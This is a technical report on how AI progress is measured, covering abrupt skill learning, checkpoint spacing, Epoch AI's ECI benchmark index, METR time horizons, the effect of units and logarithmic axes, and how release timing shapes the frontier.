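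An extension of the theory covers skills that depend on each other. In this version, the time a network takes to learn a skill is proportional to the skill's difficulty, given the skills already learned, divided by how often the data require it. In an experiment with 32 tasks, each task needed one skill of its own and one that it shared with other tasks. The loss on one task dropped halfway when the network learned the task's own skill, paused, and dropped again when the network learned the shared one. Shared skills like this would make thresholds bunch together, because learning one completes every task that lacked only that skill.

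Jumps can remain visible in an average if it covers few enough parts. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to produce 16 bits, each of which depended on three bits of the input. The total loss had long plateaus and sharp drops, and the drops came when the network learned the rule for a particular output bit. The average over these 16 parts was still visibly jagged, while Minniti's average over 64 looked smooth.

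In language models, a measure aimed at one ability can reveal what the overall loss conceals. A standard example is in-context learning, the ability to make better predictions by using earlier text. Researchers measure it as

in-context learning score = loss on the 500th token − loss on the 50th token

Subtracting one loss from the other removes most of what they share, such as the effect of the model's general competence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the resulting score changed abruptly in one set of models between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, as the attention components behind induction formed. The overall loss showed only a small bump.

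That method requires knowing which ability to look for. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) searched for abrupt changes without choosing abilities in advance. Its method, POLCA, divides each token's change in loss among directions in which the model's parameters moved. It then groups tokens whose losses changed together along the same direction.

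Kangaslahti and colleagues tested POLCA on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers, recording losses every 20 training steps. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits of the answer but could not isolate carrying, because at most 51% of the tokens in any group involved a carry. With POLCA, the highest share in any group was 97%. The average loss had flattened by step 1,000, yet 35.5% of the POLCA groups, and none of the groups based on ordinary loss, had what they call a hidden breakthrough after that point.

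The 35.5% figure needs caution. The test finds the moment when a curve accelerates most and checks whether, on average across the group, it comes after step 1,000. It sets no minimum for how strong that acceleration must be, so a group can pass with a fairly gentle change. The recovery of carrying is better evidence, because the researchers could check it against the sums. They found similar patterns in a model trained on Wikipedia, where some groups matched points of grammar, but that model had only 40 million parameters.

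Larger models also seem to learn skills in a consistent order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, tested models of 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 tasks at different points in training. They recorded when each model first passed a fixed accuracy on each task. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The order was similar even across models from different developers, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and tasks that combined two skills usually came after the skills themselves. If this holds more widely, the choice of tasks partly determines how sudden progress looks on a benchmark. The average score will jump if models learn the chosen tasks at about the same time, and rise gradually if the tasks are spread across the whole order.

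### How often researchers save checkpoints

Everything a model learns between two checkpoints, or saved copies, appears to arrive at once, so the spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can judge how abrupt a change was.

The Pythia developers saved checkpoints at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) until step 143,000. When Baherwani and colleagues found that an ability had appeared between two neighboring checkpoints, the change could have taken 10 steps or 900. Either is fast, at less than 0.7% of the run, but the two would suggest different things about how the model learned.

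Liu and colleagues had checkpoints roughly every 20 billion tokens. That is often enough to show the order in which models learn skills, but a change as fast as the one in in-context learning, which took about 2.5 billion tokens, could easily happen between two checkpoints. Their results are therefore little help in judging how suddenly models learn each skill.

Uneven spacing between checkpoints can also make separate jumps look simultaneous. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports that the use of short stretches of context and the use of long ones appeared to improve at the same time in BERT, an early Google language model. The paper notes that this may be because the change happened late in training, when checkpoints were further apart. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) looks for turning points using checkpoints at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800, with generally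 widening gaps. Since it assigns each turning point to a checkpoint, it dates late changes less precisely than early ones.

Saving checkpoints more often takes more storage and computing time, particularly for large models. Kangaslahti and colleagues expect that saving them less often would weaken the signal their method depends on. Researchers therefore have the most detailed evidence of abrupt learning for small models, which matter least in practice.

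Even a well-measured jump in performance can come from gradual changes inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes experiments in which many attention components each gradually took on induction, and their combined effect produced a sharp change in performance.

### How ECI joins benchmarks

A benchmark can distinguish between models only while they get some of it right and some of it wrong. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to reach their ceiling within one to three years, so no single one can show a long trend. Averaging the percentages from whichever benchmarks are current would be worse, because replacing a benchmark can change a model's average even if the model stays the same. If a model scores 90% on an old test and 10% on its replacement, the score that goes into its average falls by 80 points.

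ECI solves this by estimating how hard each benchmark is. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind gave each model m one ability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, s. They assumed that

score of m on b = σ(s_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-curve from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point, so a benchmark with a steep slope soon saturates, while one with a shallow slope can separate models over a wider range of ability.

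The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models link their benchmarks. Suppose test X has difficulty 0, test Y is of unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. Model A scores 73% on X, which puts its ability at 1. Model B has taken only Y, where it scores 50%. A third model has taken both. It scores 88% on X, so its ability is 2, and 27% on Y, so Y's difficulty is 3. B's 50% on Y therefore puts its ability at 3, two units above A's.

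The real calculation finds all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimizing the squared errors in the predicted scores. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer because they would connect the tests poorly. Adding the same number to every ability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. The paper therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year.

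The published index is scaled to fit its two anchor models. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* and *Methodology*, respectively, the index uses 41 benchmarks, and the current version also uses Bayesian statistics, which build uncertainty into the estimates. *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes that if a model has several results on one benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort, ECI takes the highest. This favors models tested in more ways.

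### One number per model

ECI assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. The researchers acknowledge that this is not literally true, but it works fairly well. Across benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the fitted curves explain on average 81% of the variation. The exceptions show where models specialize. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing real software problems, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests working out where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. A separate analysis of much the same data found that two numbers account for most of the variation. One resembles general ability, and the other, named "Claudiness", reflects strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

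ECI also treats equal distances on its scale as equal gains, and the sigmoid largely determines which score increases count as equal. On a given benchmark, a rise from 90% to 95% counts the same as a rise from 50% to about 68%. The researchers also tried replacing the sigmoid with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which makes a rise from 90% to 95% equal to a rise from 50% to 55%. The two versions predicted scores about equally well, so the data do not establish which spacing is right.

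Agreement with other indices does not settle this either. *Messier* (2026), which uses task-level results from a different set of benchmarks, ranks 74 models in nearly the same order as ECI, with a correlation of 0.84. But stretching part of a scale can bend a straight trend without changing the ranking. Fithian points out that, unlike a time horizon, ECI is not tied to anything measurable outside the index. This lets it combine many kinds of tests but makes its scores harder to interpret.

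ECI also starts from benchmark averages instead of answers to individual questions, since many benchmarks publish only the averages. Any jumps on single questions are therefore lost before the calculation begins. The result also depends on how questions are divided into benchmarks, because splitting one benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles the weight of its questions.

### How new benchmarks can bend the index

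The index can change slope even when every skill improves at a constant rate. Imagine that models gain 1 unit a year in coding and 0.2 in factual knowledge. At first, half of the tests cover each skill. Then evaluators retire some of the knowledge tests and add coding tests, so that four-fifths of a new model's scores depend on coding. If the index behaves like a weighted average, it goes as follows:

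| Year | Coding | Knowledge | Share of coding tests | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 50% | 1.40 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 80% | 2.84 |

The index rises by 0.60 in one year and by 0.84 in the next, which looks like a 40% speed-up. ECI's calculation is more complicated than a weighted average, but it gives each model only one ability score, so it can't show that coding and knowledge improve at different rates.

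Epoch AI's indices for separate fields are a limited check on the effects of averaging, because they reuse the difficulties and slopes from the general index. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* says that for this reason they cannot show long-term trends within a field.

New benchmarks can also cause a level jump. When a test is so hard that almost every model scores near zero, its difficulty can't be estimated well from the results. The researchers think ECI probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks somewhat, which makes it overestimate the ability of the first models to do well on them. If the difficulty estimates were 0.3 units too high for half of the benchmarks a model had taken, its estimated ability would be about 0.15 units too high, or about three months of progress at the frontier's usual rate. Epoch AI recalculates the index as new data arrive, so later results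 would correct the difficulty estimates and shrink the jump.

Retiring a saturated benchmark has less effect on the newest models' estimates, because they all score near 100% and the test hardly influences them. But it leaves fewer tests in common with older models, so the estimated distance between the two generations depends on fewer results.

An alternative is to fix the difficulty of older benchmarks before adding new ones. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which tracks quality-adjusted prices of AI services, does this with GPQA Diamond as its reference point, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fixing difficulties keeps past estimates from changing with every update, but any error in them carries over to each later generation. The paper therefore tests its reference benchmarks first and repeats the calculation with a different set.

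### How well the index passes its tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests how much its trend depends on the choice of data and scale. Across 100 runs that each left out a random group of benchmarks, the frontier's median rate of progress was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the original 0.55, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to fix the scale made little difference. Including the sparse data from before 2023 mattered more, lowering the rate to 0.42.

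These results suggest that no small group of tests is responsible for the overall rise. They give less reason to trust bends in the trend, because if benchmarks in general have shifted from knowledge towards coding, a random selection of them will show the same shift, and so will an index built from it.

The researchers also looked for signs that companies train their models to do well on well-known tests. They compared benchmarks that at least one major AI company had reported in its own publications with benchmarks that none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equivalent to two to three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the difference may be due to chance. With only 9 benchmarks in one group and 10 in the other, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

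Finally, they simulated a sudden acceleration to see how soon they could detect it in the index. In a typical simulation, they generated 30 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty and 600 models over ten years, and gave each model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks. From a chosen date, the models improved twice as fast. They then estimated abilities from the scores alone, fitted a line with one break to the frontier, and checked whether the slope had increased by more than a set factor.

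With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half to four times the standard level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. A fourfold or eightfold acceleration was not much easier to detect than a twofold one.

The method also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the simulated models did not accelerate, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on the noise and the length of the period. If a real acceleration had a 10% chance of happening in a given period and the method never missed one, only about 23% of reported accelerations would be real. The researchers recommend treating a reported acceleration as a reason to investigate further, which also applies to the near-doubling that the method found in real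 scores from April 2024.

The simulations probably understate the problem. Each simulated model had one true ability and took a random selection of benchmarks. Real models have uneven skills, and evaluators choose newer tests for newer models. The simulated data could not contain bends caused by a changing mix of tests, so the 38% does not include false alarms of that kind.

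## How units and logarithmic axes change the shape of a trend

The S-curve inside ECI determines the units of its scale. Every chart of AI progress depends on a similar choice of units, and a trend that is straight in one unit may curve upwards or flatten out in another. But an ordinary change of units cannot create or remove a true jump in level.

### What a change of units can and cannot do

Let y be a score that changes over time, and let g be a continuous, strictly increasing function that converts it to a new unit. If y steps from 40 to 60 on one day, the converted score steps from g(40) to g(60), which is higher because g is strictly increasing. If y has no step on a given day, the converted score has none either, because g is continuous.

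Pass-or-fail scoring can turn smooth improvement into a jump because it is not continuous, with credit going from zero to one at the cutoff. Scores on a saturated benchmark are not strictly increasing, since every model above a certain level gets 100%, and this can hide a jump.

Rates of progress depend much more on the unit. By the chain rule,

rate in the new unit = g′(y) × rate in the old unit

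where g′(y) is the slope of the conversion at the current score. If y rises at a constant rate, the converted trend speeds up wherever g gets steeper and slows down wherever g gets flatter.

If the rate of progress suddenly doubles, it also doubles at that moment in every smoothly related unit, because g′(y) is the same just before and just after. But analysts compare average rates over months or years, and in that time the score moves to parts of the scale where g′ is different. The same doubling may then look like a tripling or no change.

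In the invented series below, the best model's odds of answering a question correctly triple every year. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

| Year | Score | Gain in percentage points | Gain in doublings of the score | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – | – | – |
| 1 | 25% | 15 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 50% | 25 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 75% | 25 | 0.58 | 1.10 |
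| 4 | 90% | 15 | 0.26 | 1.10 |

Progress speeds up and then slows down on the raw axis, slows down every year on the logarithmic axis, and is steady in log-odds. Measured in halvings of the error rate, the yearly gains are 0.26, 0.58, 1.00 and 1.32, so progress speeds up every year.

If the rise from 50% to 75% had happened overnight at the end of year 2, all the axes would show a step, but its size would differ. Measured as AI Impacts does, in years of progress at the earlier rate, the step would equal 1.25 years on the percentage-point axis, one year on the log-odds axis and half a year on the logarithmic axis.

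### What a logarithmic axis compresses

On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios. Going from 1 minute to 2 covers the same distance as going from 8 hours to 16, although the second gain is 480 times as large in minutes. A quantity with a constant doubling time follows a straight line, and a bend means the doubling time has changed.

Doubling the longest time horizon on a chart adds as much as all the progress from zero to that point, so anything more than a doubling is a larger absolute gain than everything before it. Lewis gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, for which METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later and was estimated at 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than Opus 4.5's entire horizon. On a logarithmic axis, the same gain is 1.3 doublings, about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 (around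 4 minutes) to Opus 4.5.

AI Impacts' formula puts Opus 4.6 about four months ahead of the trend from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5 if time horizons grow exponentially, and almost four years ahead if they grow linearly.

METR found that an exponential trend fitted its data on models released between early 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. However, a straight line on a logarithmic chart is not enough to predict what comes next. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four differently shaped trends to a later version of the data. All four fitted about equally well and gave similar values for the past, but their forecasts differed greatly.

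A logarithmic axis also makes uncertainty at the top look smaller. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The lower end is barely above the central estimate for Opus 4.5, and the upper end is more than twice as long as any task METR used. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the difficulty has continued with newer models.

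### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR first times skilled professionals on each task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which averages their logarithms. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. For the 29% of tasks without usable times, METR relied on an expert's estimate.

Each AI model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a logistic curve to the results of each model separately:

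chance of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here σ is the same S-curve that ECI uses, t is the human time, and the fit determines h and β. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. With a 50% horizon of one hour and a slope of 1, a model would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks, so its 80% horizon would be 15 minutes.

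A model's success rate on individual tasks near its 50% horizon can be far from 50%. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR fits one curve to tasks of all lengths, so mistakes on easy tasks can change the estimate for hard ones. Alexander Barry showed this in a research note for METR (2026) by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This change lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length.

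Fitting other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The two horizons are also not measured independently. METR (2026) points out in another note that a model's 80% horizon can drop when the model gets better at tasks it usually fails.

Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope, but inflating only the newest models' horizons makes the end of the line steeper. Errors in the human times may do this. The longest recorded times are probably too long on average, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Barry's rough correction lowered Opus 4.6's horizon by 25–40% but made little difference to models before Opus 4.5. The reduction was 36% for METR's own curve, equivalent to about four and a half months of progress if horizons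 double every seven months. Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

### Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes

METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian tested this on METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight-line relationship with a flexible curve f, a spline that can bend but never fall:

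log-odds of success = a − β × f(log₂ t)

Each AI model has its own ability, a, but all models share β and the curve f, so every model's results help estimate how difficulty changes with human time. Barry had already tried splines, but fitted a separate one to each model, and they predicted no better than a simpler method.

A more elaborate version also gives each task its own difficulty, which depends partly on how long it takes humans and partly on the family of similar tasks it belongs to. This version allows for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. Models passed every attempt or failed every attempt in 83% of model-task pairs, but the figure would have been about 60% if attempts were independent.

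Nguyen and Fithian found that task difficulty for AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rises. A 25-minute task is on average only slightly harder than a 3-minute one. Two models with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes therefore have similar chances of success on tasks of any given length, even though one horizon is almost four times the other.

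To check that the flexible curve was not just fitting noise, they repeatedly left out a fifth of the task families and predicted the results for those families. Both versions beat the straight-line method on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the methods gave nearly the same results.

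One can infer from this that steady progress in ability would produce a burst in time horizons. Suppose that difficulty rises by one unit with each doubling of human time, but by only one unit in total between 2 and 32 minutes. If ability rises by one unit every six months, the horizon changes as follows:

| Month | Ability | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 seconds |
| 6 | 1 | 1 minute |
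| 12 | 2 | 2 minutes |
| 18 | 3 | 32 minutes |
| 24 | 4 | 64 minutes |
| 30 | 5 | 128 minutes |

The horizon doubles in every half-year except one, when it grows sixteenfold. On a logarithmic chart, progress would seem to speed up and then slow down again. A chart that ended at month 18 would show only the speed-up.

Frontier models crossed most of this range between GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which METR put at about 50 minutes in early 2025. The apparent speed-up of 2024 falls within that period, so the flat stretch may explain it.

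However, METR's published horizons seem to contain little of this burst. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' estimated abilities directly, rescaled to minutes, and these matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's method assumes that difficulty rises steadily with task length and uses each model's results on tasks of every length, so a flat stretch in the middle has little effect on its estimates. The burst would appear in horizons calculated with the flexible curve. So if METR's own series bends in 2024, the flat stretch is probably not the main reason.

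Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential growth. Neither their method nor METR's uses release dates to estimate horizons, so the growth over time is an empirical finding rather than a result of the choice of curve. But they warn that the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how difficult it is may change again for tasks longer than those in METR's collection, which would distort future trends.

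### Errors in the human times

METR treats each task's human time as exactly known and leaves out failed human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis with the uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons were less certain. Taking failed attempts into account raised them by 28–47%. If human times were systematically off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a seven-month doubling time, this error would change the date at which AI reached a given horizon by about eight months, but it would leave the doubling time unchanged.

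The doubling time could change if the error in recorded times grew with task length. Recorded times for long tasks would be too short if METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler could not test. Suppose recorded times are correct for one-minute tasks but only half the typical person's time for 17-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. Ten measured doublings would really be eleven, and a doubling time of 7 months would become 6.4. Even this fairly large bias would change the doubling time by less than 10%.

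The long-run rate also held up when METR (2026) revised its set of tasks. The doubling time was still 196 days when METR kept the old estimates for models from before 2023.

These results are compatible with those of Nguyen and Fithian, because a doubling time fitted to several years of data averages out local distortions and can stay the same even if parts of the scale exaggerate progress. The robustness checks are good evidence that horizons have grown roughly exponentially, but much weaker evidence about whether the pace changed partway through.

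Redefining the horizon can change the trend far more than correcting the human times. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR timed. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

The gap has a simple mathematical explanation. People's success rates also fall on longer tasks, but less steeply than the models' do. If both slopes stay constant, the point where the two curves cross grows faster than the 50% horizon by a factor of

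model's slope / (model's slope − human slope)

If the human curve is 72% as steep as the model's, the factor is about 3.6, which is enough to account for the whole difference. The factor grows as the two slopes get closer, so improvement that is steady under one definition can look explosive under the other.

### Measures with and without a ceiling

A percentage score cannot exceed 100%, while a time horizon has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues studied how this difference affects the gap between leading models and cheaper ones, assuming that compute grows exponentially for both but faster for the leaders. They proved that the gap eventually shrinks to zero on any measure with an upper limit, provided that performance is a smooth function of compute and never falls as compute increases. If a measure has no upper limit and grows regularly enough, the gap closes only if the measure grows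 more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

The same distinction affects trends over time. Suppose a task, like a long answer under exact-match scoring, succeeds only if every step is right. With an error rate of ε per step, the longest task with a 50% chance of success has about 0.69/ε steps. If the error rate falls tenfold each year, the two measures look very different:

| Year | Errors per step | Success on a 100-step task | Length of task with 50% success |
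|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 1 | 1% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 2 | 0.1% | 90% | 693 steps |
| 3 | 0.01% | 99% | 6,931 steps |

The percentage score rises quickly and then almost stops, while the horizon keeps growing tenfold. So neither a slowdown in the score near 100% nor a steepening horizon curve on a linear axis is evidence that the pace of AI progress has changed. In this example, a change of pace would mean that the error rate starts falling faster or more slowly, which would bend the horizon's line on a logarithmic axis.

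The choice of unit also changes the shape of progress in chess. If a program gains 100 Elo points a year, its Elo trend is a straight line. Its expected score against an opponent that started out equal and didn't improve rises by less each year, from 50% to 64%, 76%, 85% and 91%. Its Bradley–Terry strength, a measure in which doubling a player's strength doubles its odds of winning, grows by 78% a year, so it rises by more each year.

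Which measure to use depends on the purpose. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and wants each piece to be correct, so better models help less and less once the success rate is near 100%. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task and benefits from every increase in the horizon.

For some dangerous abilities, most of the harm may come from crossing a threshold, such as being able to guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon. A model crosses the threshold on the same date in any unit that keeps scores in the same order. Forecasts of that date still depend on the unit, because a straight line fitted to percentages reaches the threshold at a different time from one fitted to their logarithms.

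### Whether equal distances mean equal gains

Lewis goes further and objects that even a perfectly measured score may have no fixed relationship to capability. To measure capability, a score has to reflect the skill being tested, and that skill has to correspond to what people mean by capability. Loose links are enough for ranking. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a math test is probably better at math than someone who gets 4, but it would be odd to call that person 50% better. Claims about acceleration compare the sizes of gains, so they need much tighter links.

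Lewis argues that without the assumption that every benchmark follows the same S-curve, ECI's results establish only the order of the models. Time horizons use real units, but the time people need may grow exponentially with a task's difficulty. If so, horizons could grow exponentially while ability grows steadily. On METR's tasks, each time the horizon doubles, the share of tasks a model completes rises by about 6 percentage points.

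If capability were proportional to horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a greater advance than all the progress from the invention of computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis takes this as a reason to doubt the unit.

The argument is strong against general claims that AI capability is growing exponentially, but weaker against claims that specify a unit. Horizons on METR's tasks have grown exponentially over the long run, whatever that implies about capability in general. Lewis also accepts that people can often compare large gaps without an exact scale, and considers economic measures the least bad summary because people already care about amounts of money and numbers of jobs.

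Models behind the frontier can help distinguish a distorted scale from a real speed-up. A distortion affects a particular range of scores, so a company that reaches that range two years after the leaders should show the same burst two years later. If progress itself sped up, models at different levels should speed up at about the same time. The test is not conclusive, because a real speed-up can also reach other companies late if new training methods take time to spread from the leaders.

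## How release dates and the choice of best model space out the data

A chart of public models gains a point only when a company releases one, so the spacing of releases affects the size of the steps. If ability rises at a steady r points a year and g years pass between two releases, the second model scores higher than the first by

step = r × g

ECI's frontier has recently risen by 14 points a year. At that pace, monthly releases would produce steps of 1.2 points, quarterly releases steps of 3.5 points, and yearly releases steps of 14 points, even though the underlying progress would be the same.

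Competition makes the steps smaller. If n equally good companies each release a model every g years, at evenly spaced times, the frontier gets a new point every g/n years and each step shrinks to r × g/n. Three companies on six-month cycles would produce steps of 2.3 points instead of 7. A company three months behind the leader reduces the steps less, because its new model raises the frontier only when the leader has released nothing for more than three months.

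Companies do not release models at regular intervals. If releases come at random moments, the longest of k gaps is expected to be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k times as long as the average gap. For 12 gaps, that is 3.1 times as long, so even if capability improves at a steady pace, one jump between releases about three times the usual size is normal.

### The ECI frontier at different sampling rates

Epoch AI had scored roughly 230 models by 1 September 2026. The table below lists every model from GPT-4 onward that had the highest ECI score when it was released. Two models have no interval because their scores fix the scale.

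| Model | Release date | ECI | 90% interval | Step | Days since last record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 | – | – |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 | 0.3 | 352 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9 Apr 2024 | 127.6 | 123.0–128.8 | 1.1 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 | 1.2 | 34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 130.0 | fixed | 1.2 | 38 |
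| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | 6.6 | 84 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | 6.0 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | 2.0 | 104 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | 2.4 | 16 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | 0.5 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | fixed | 2.5 | 58 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | 0.3 | 61 |
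| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | 2.8 | 42 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | 2.0 | 23 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | 1.2 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | 2.3 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | 3.2 | 49 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | 0.8 | 47 |

Sampling the same list less often makes the largest step bigger. The last column uses AI Impacts' method to express that step as years of progress at the earlier rate.

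| How often the frontier is read | Largest step | When | Size in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every December | 16.5 | 2024 | no earlier rate |
| Every June and December | 12.7 | second half of 2024 | 2.8 |
| At every record | 6.6 | June to September 2024 | 2.0 |
| At every record, without o1-mini and o1-preview | 7.5 | 11 to 17 December 2024 | 1.4 |

The jump, measured in years, is larger in the half-yearly reading because the pace of progress was uneven. That reading combines the steps to o1-mini and o1 and compares them with the slow year before.

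The month an annual report uses can also determine whether progress appears to slow or speed up. Yearly gains in the best score would fall from 16.5 points in 2024 to 12.4 in 2025 if measured each December, but rise from about 10 points to 13.4 if measured at the end of each September.

Removing o1-mini and o1-preview, OpenAI's first two reasoning models, makes the largest step only about a point bigger, because other models take their place. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash all came out in autumn 2024 but did not beat o1-mini's score. Without o1-mini, they raise the frontier to 135.2 by 11 December, six days before o1's release. Measured in years of progress at the earlier pace, the largest step shrinks, because the three models raise that pace from 3 points a year to 5.1.

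The intervals make this estimate very uncertain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score is fixed, so all the uncertainty in the jump to o1-mini comes from o1-mini's score. The jump could be anywhere from 3 to 8 points, which is 0.8 to 2.4 years of progress at the earlier pace of 3 points a year. That pace is even less certain. If GPT-4's true score was at the bottom of its interval, the frontier had been gaining 7.3 points a year, and the jump equals only 0.7 years of progress. If it was at the top, the frontier had made no progress since GPT-4, and the formula would divide by zero.

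No model in the table had beaten Claude Fable 5 by mid-August. A reply to a post by Lifland (2026) in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* gives Epoch AI's November score for Claude Fable 5.2 as 173. Adding only that score would create a 10.5-point step, the largest on the chart. Most of that step would come from missing data, because the chart would omit models released in between, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Extending Epoch AI's line for reasoning models to early November gives 167.7, with a 90% range of 164.2 to 173.7 for the next record. Fable 5.2's score is near the top of that range.

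### Why a best-so-far series favors lucky scores

A best-so-far series stays flat until a model beats the record, then jumps. On average it runs r × g / 2 below a steadily rising line, where r is the line's rate of increase and g is the time between records. It also leaves out every model that doesn't set a record, which favors models whose measured score happens to be too high.

Suppose five companies release equally good models, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.8 points, about what the interval for GPT-5.5 Pro implies. The best of the five scores will exceed the true ability by 2.1 points on average, or almost two months of progress at the recent pace. With one company there would be no such bias, so adding competitors makes the measured trend slightly steeper even if no company improves faster. The real bias is probably smaller, because models take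 many of the same tests and their errors are partly correlated.

A lucky score also keeps later models off the list. This may have happened with GPT-4, whose March 2023 version scores 126.2 and June version only 121.9, though their intervals overlap. Without the March version, the frontier rises from 121.9 to 130 in the following year, or 7.9 points a year instead of 3. The jump to o1-mini then equals 0.6 years of earlier progress instead of 2.0. The size of this jump therefore depends more on a single measurement at the start of the series than on whether the series includes o1-mini.

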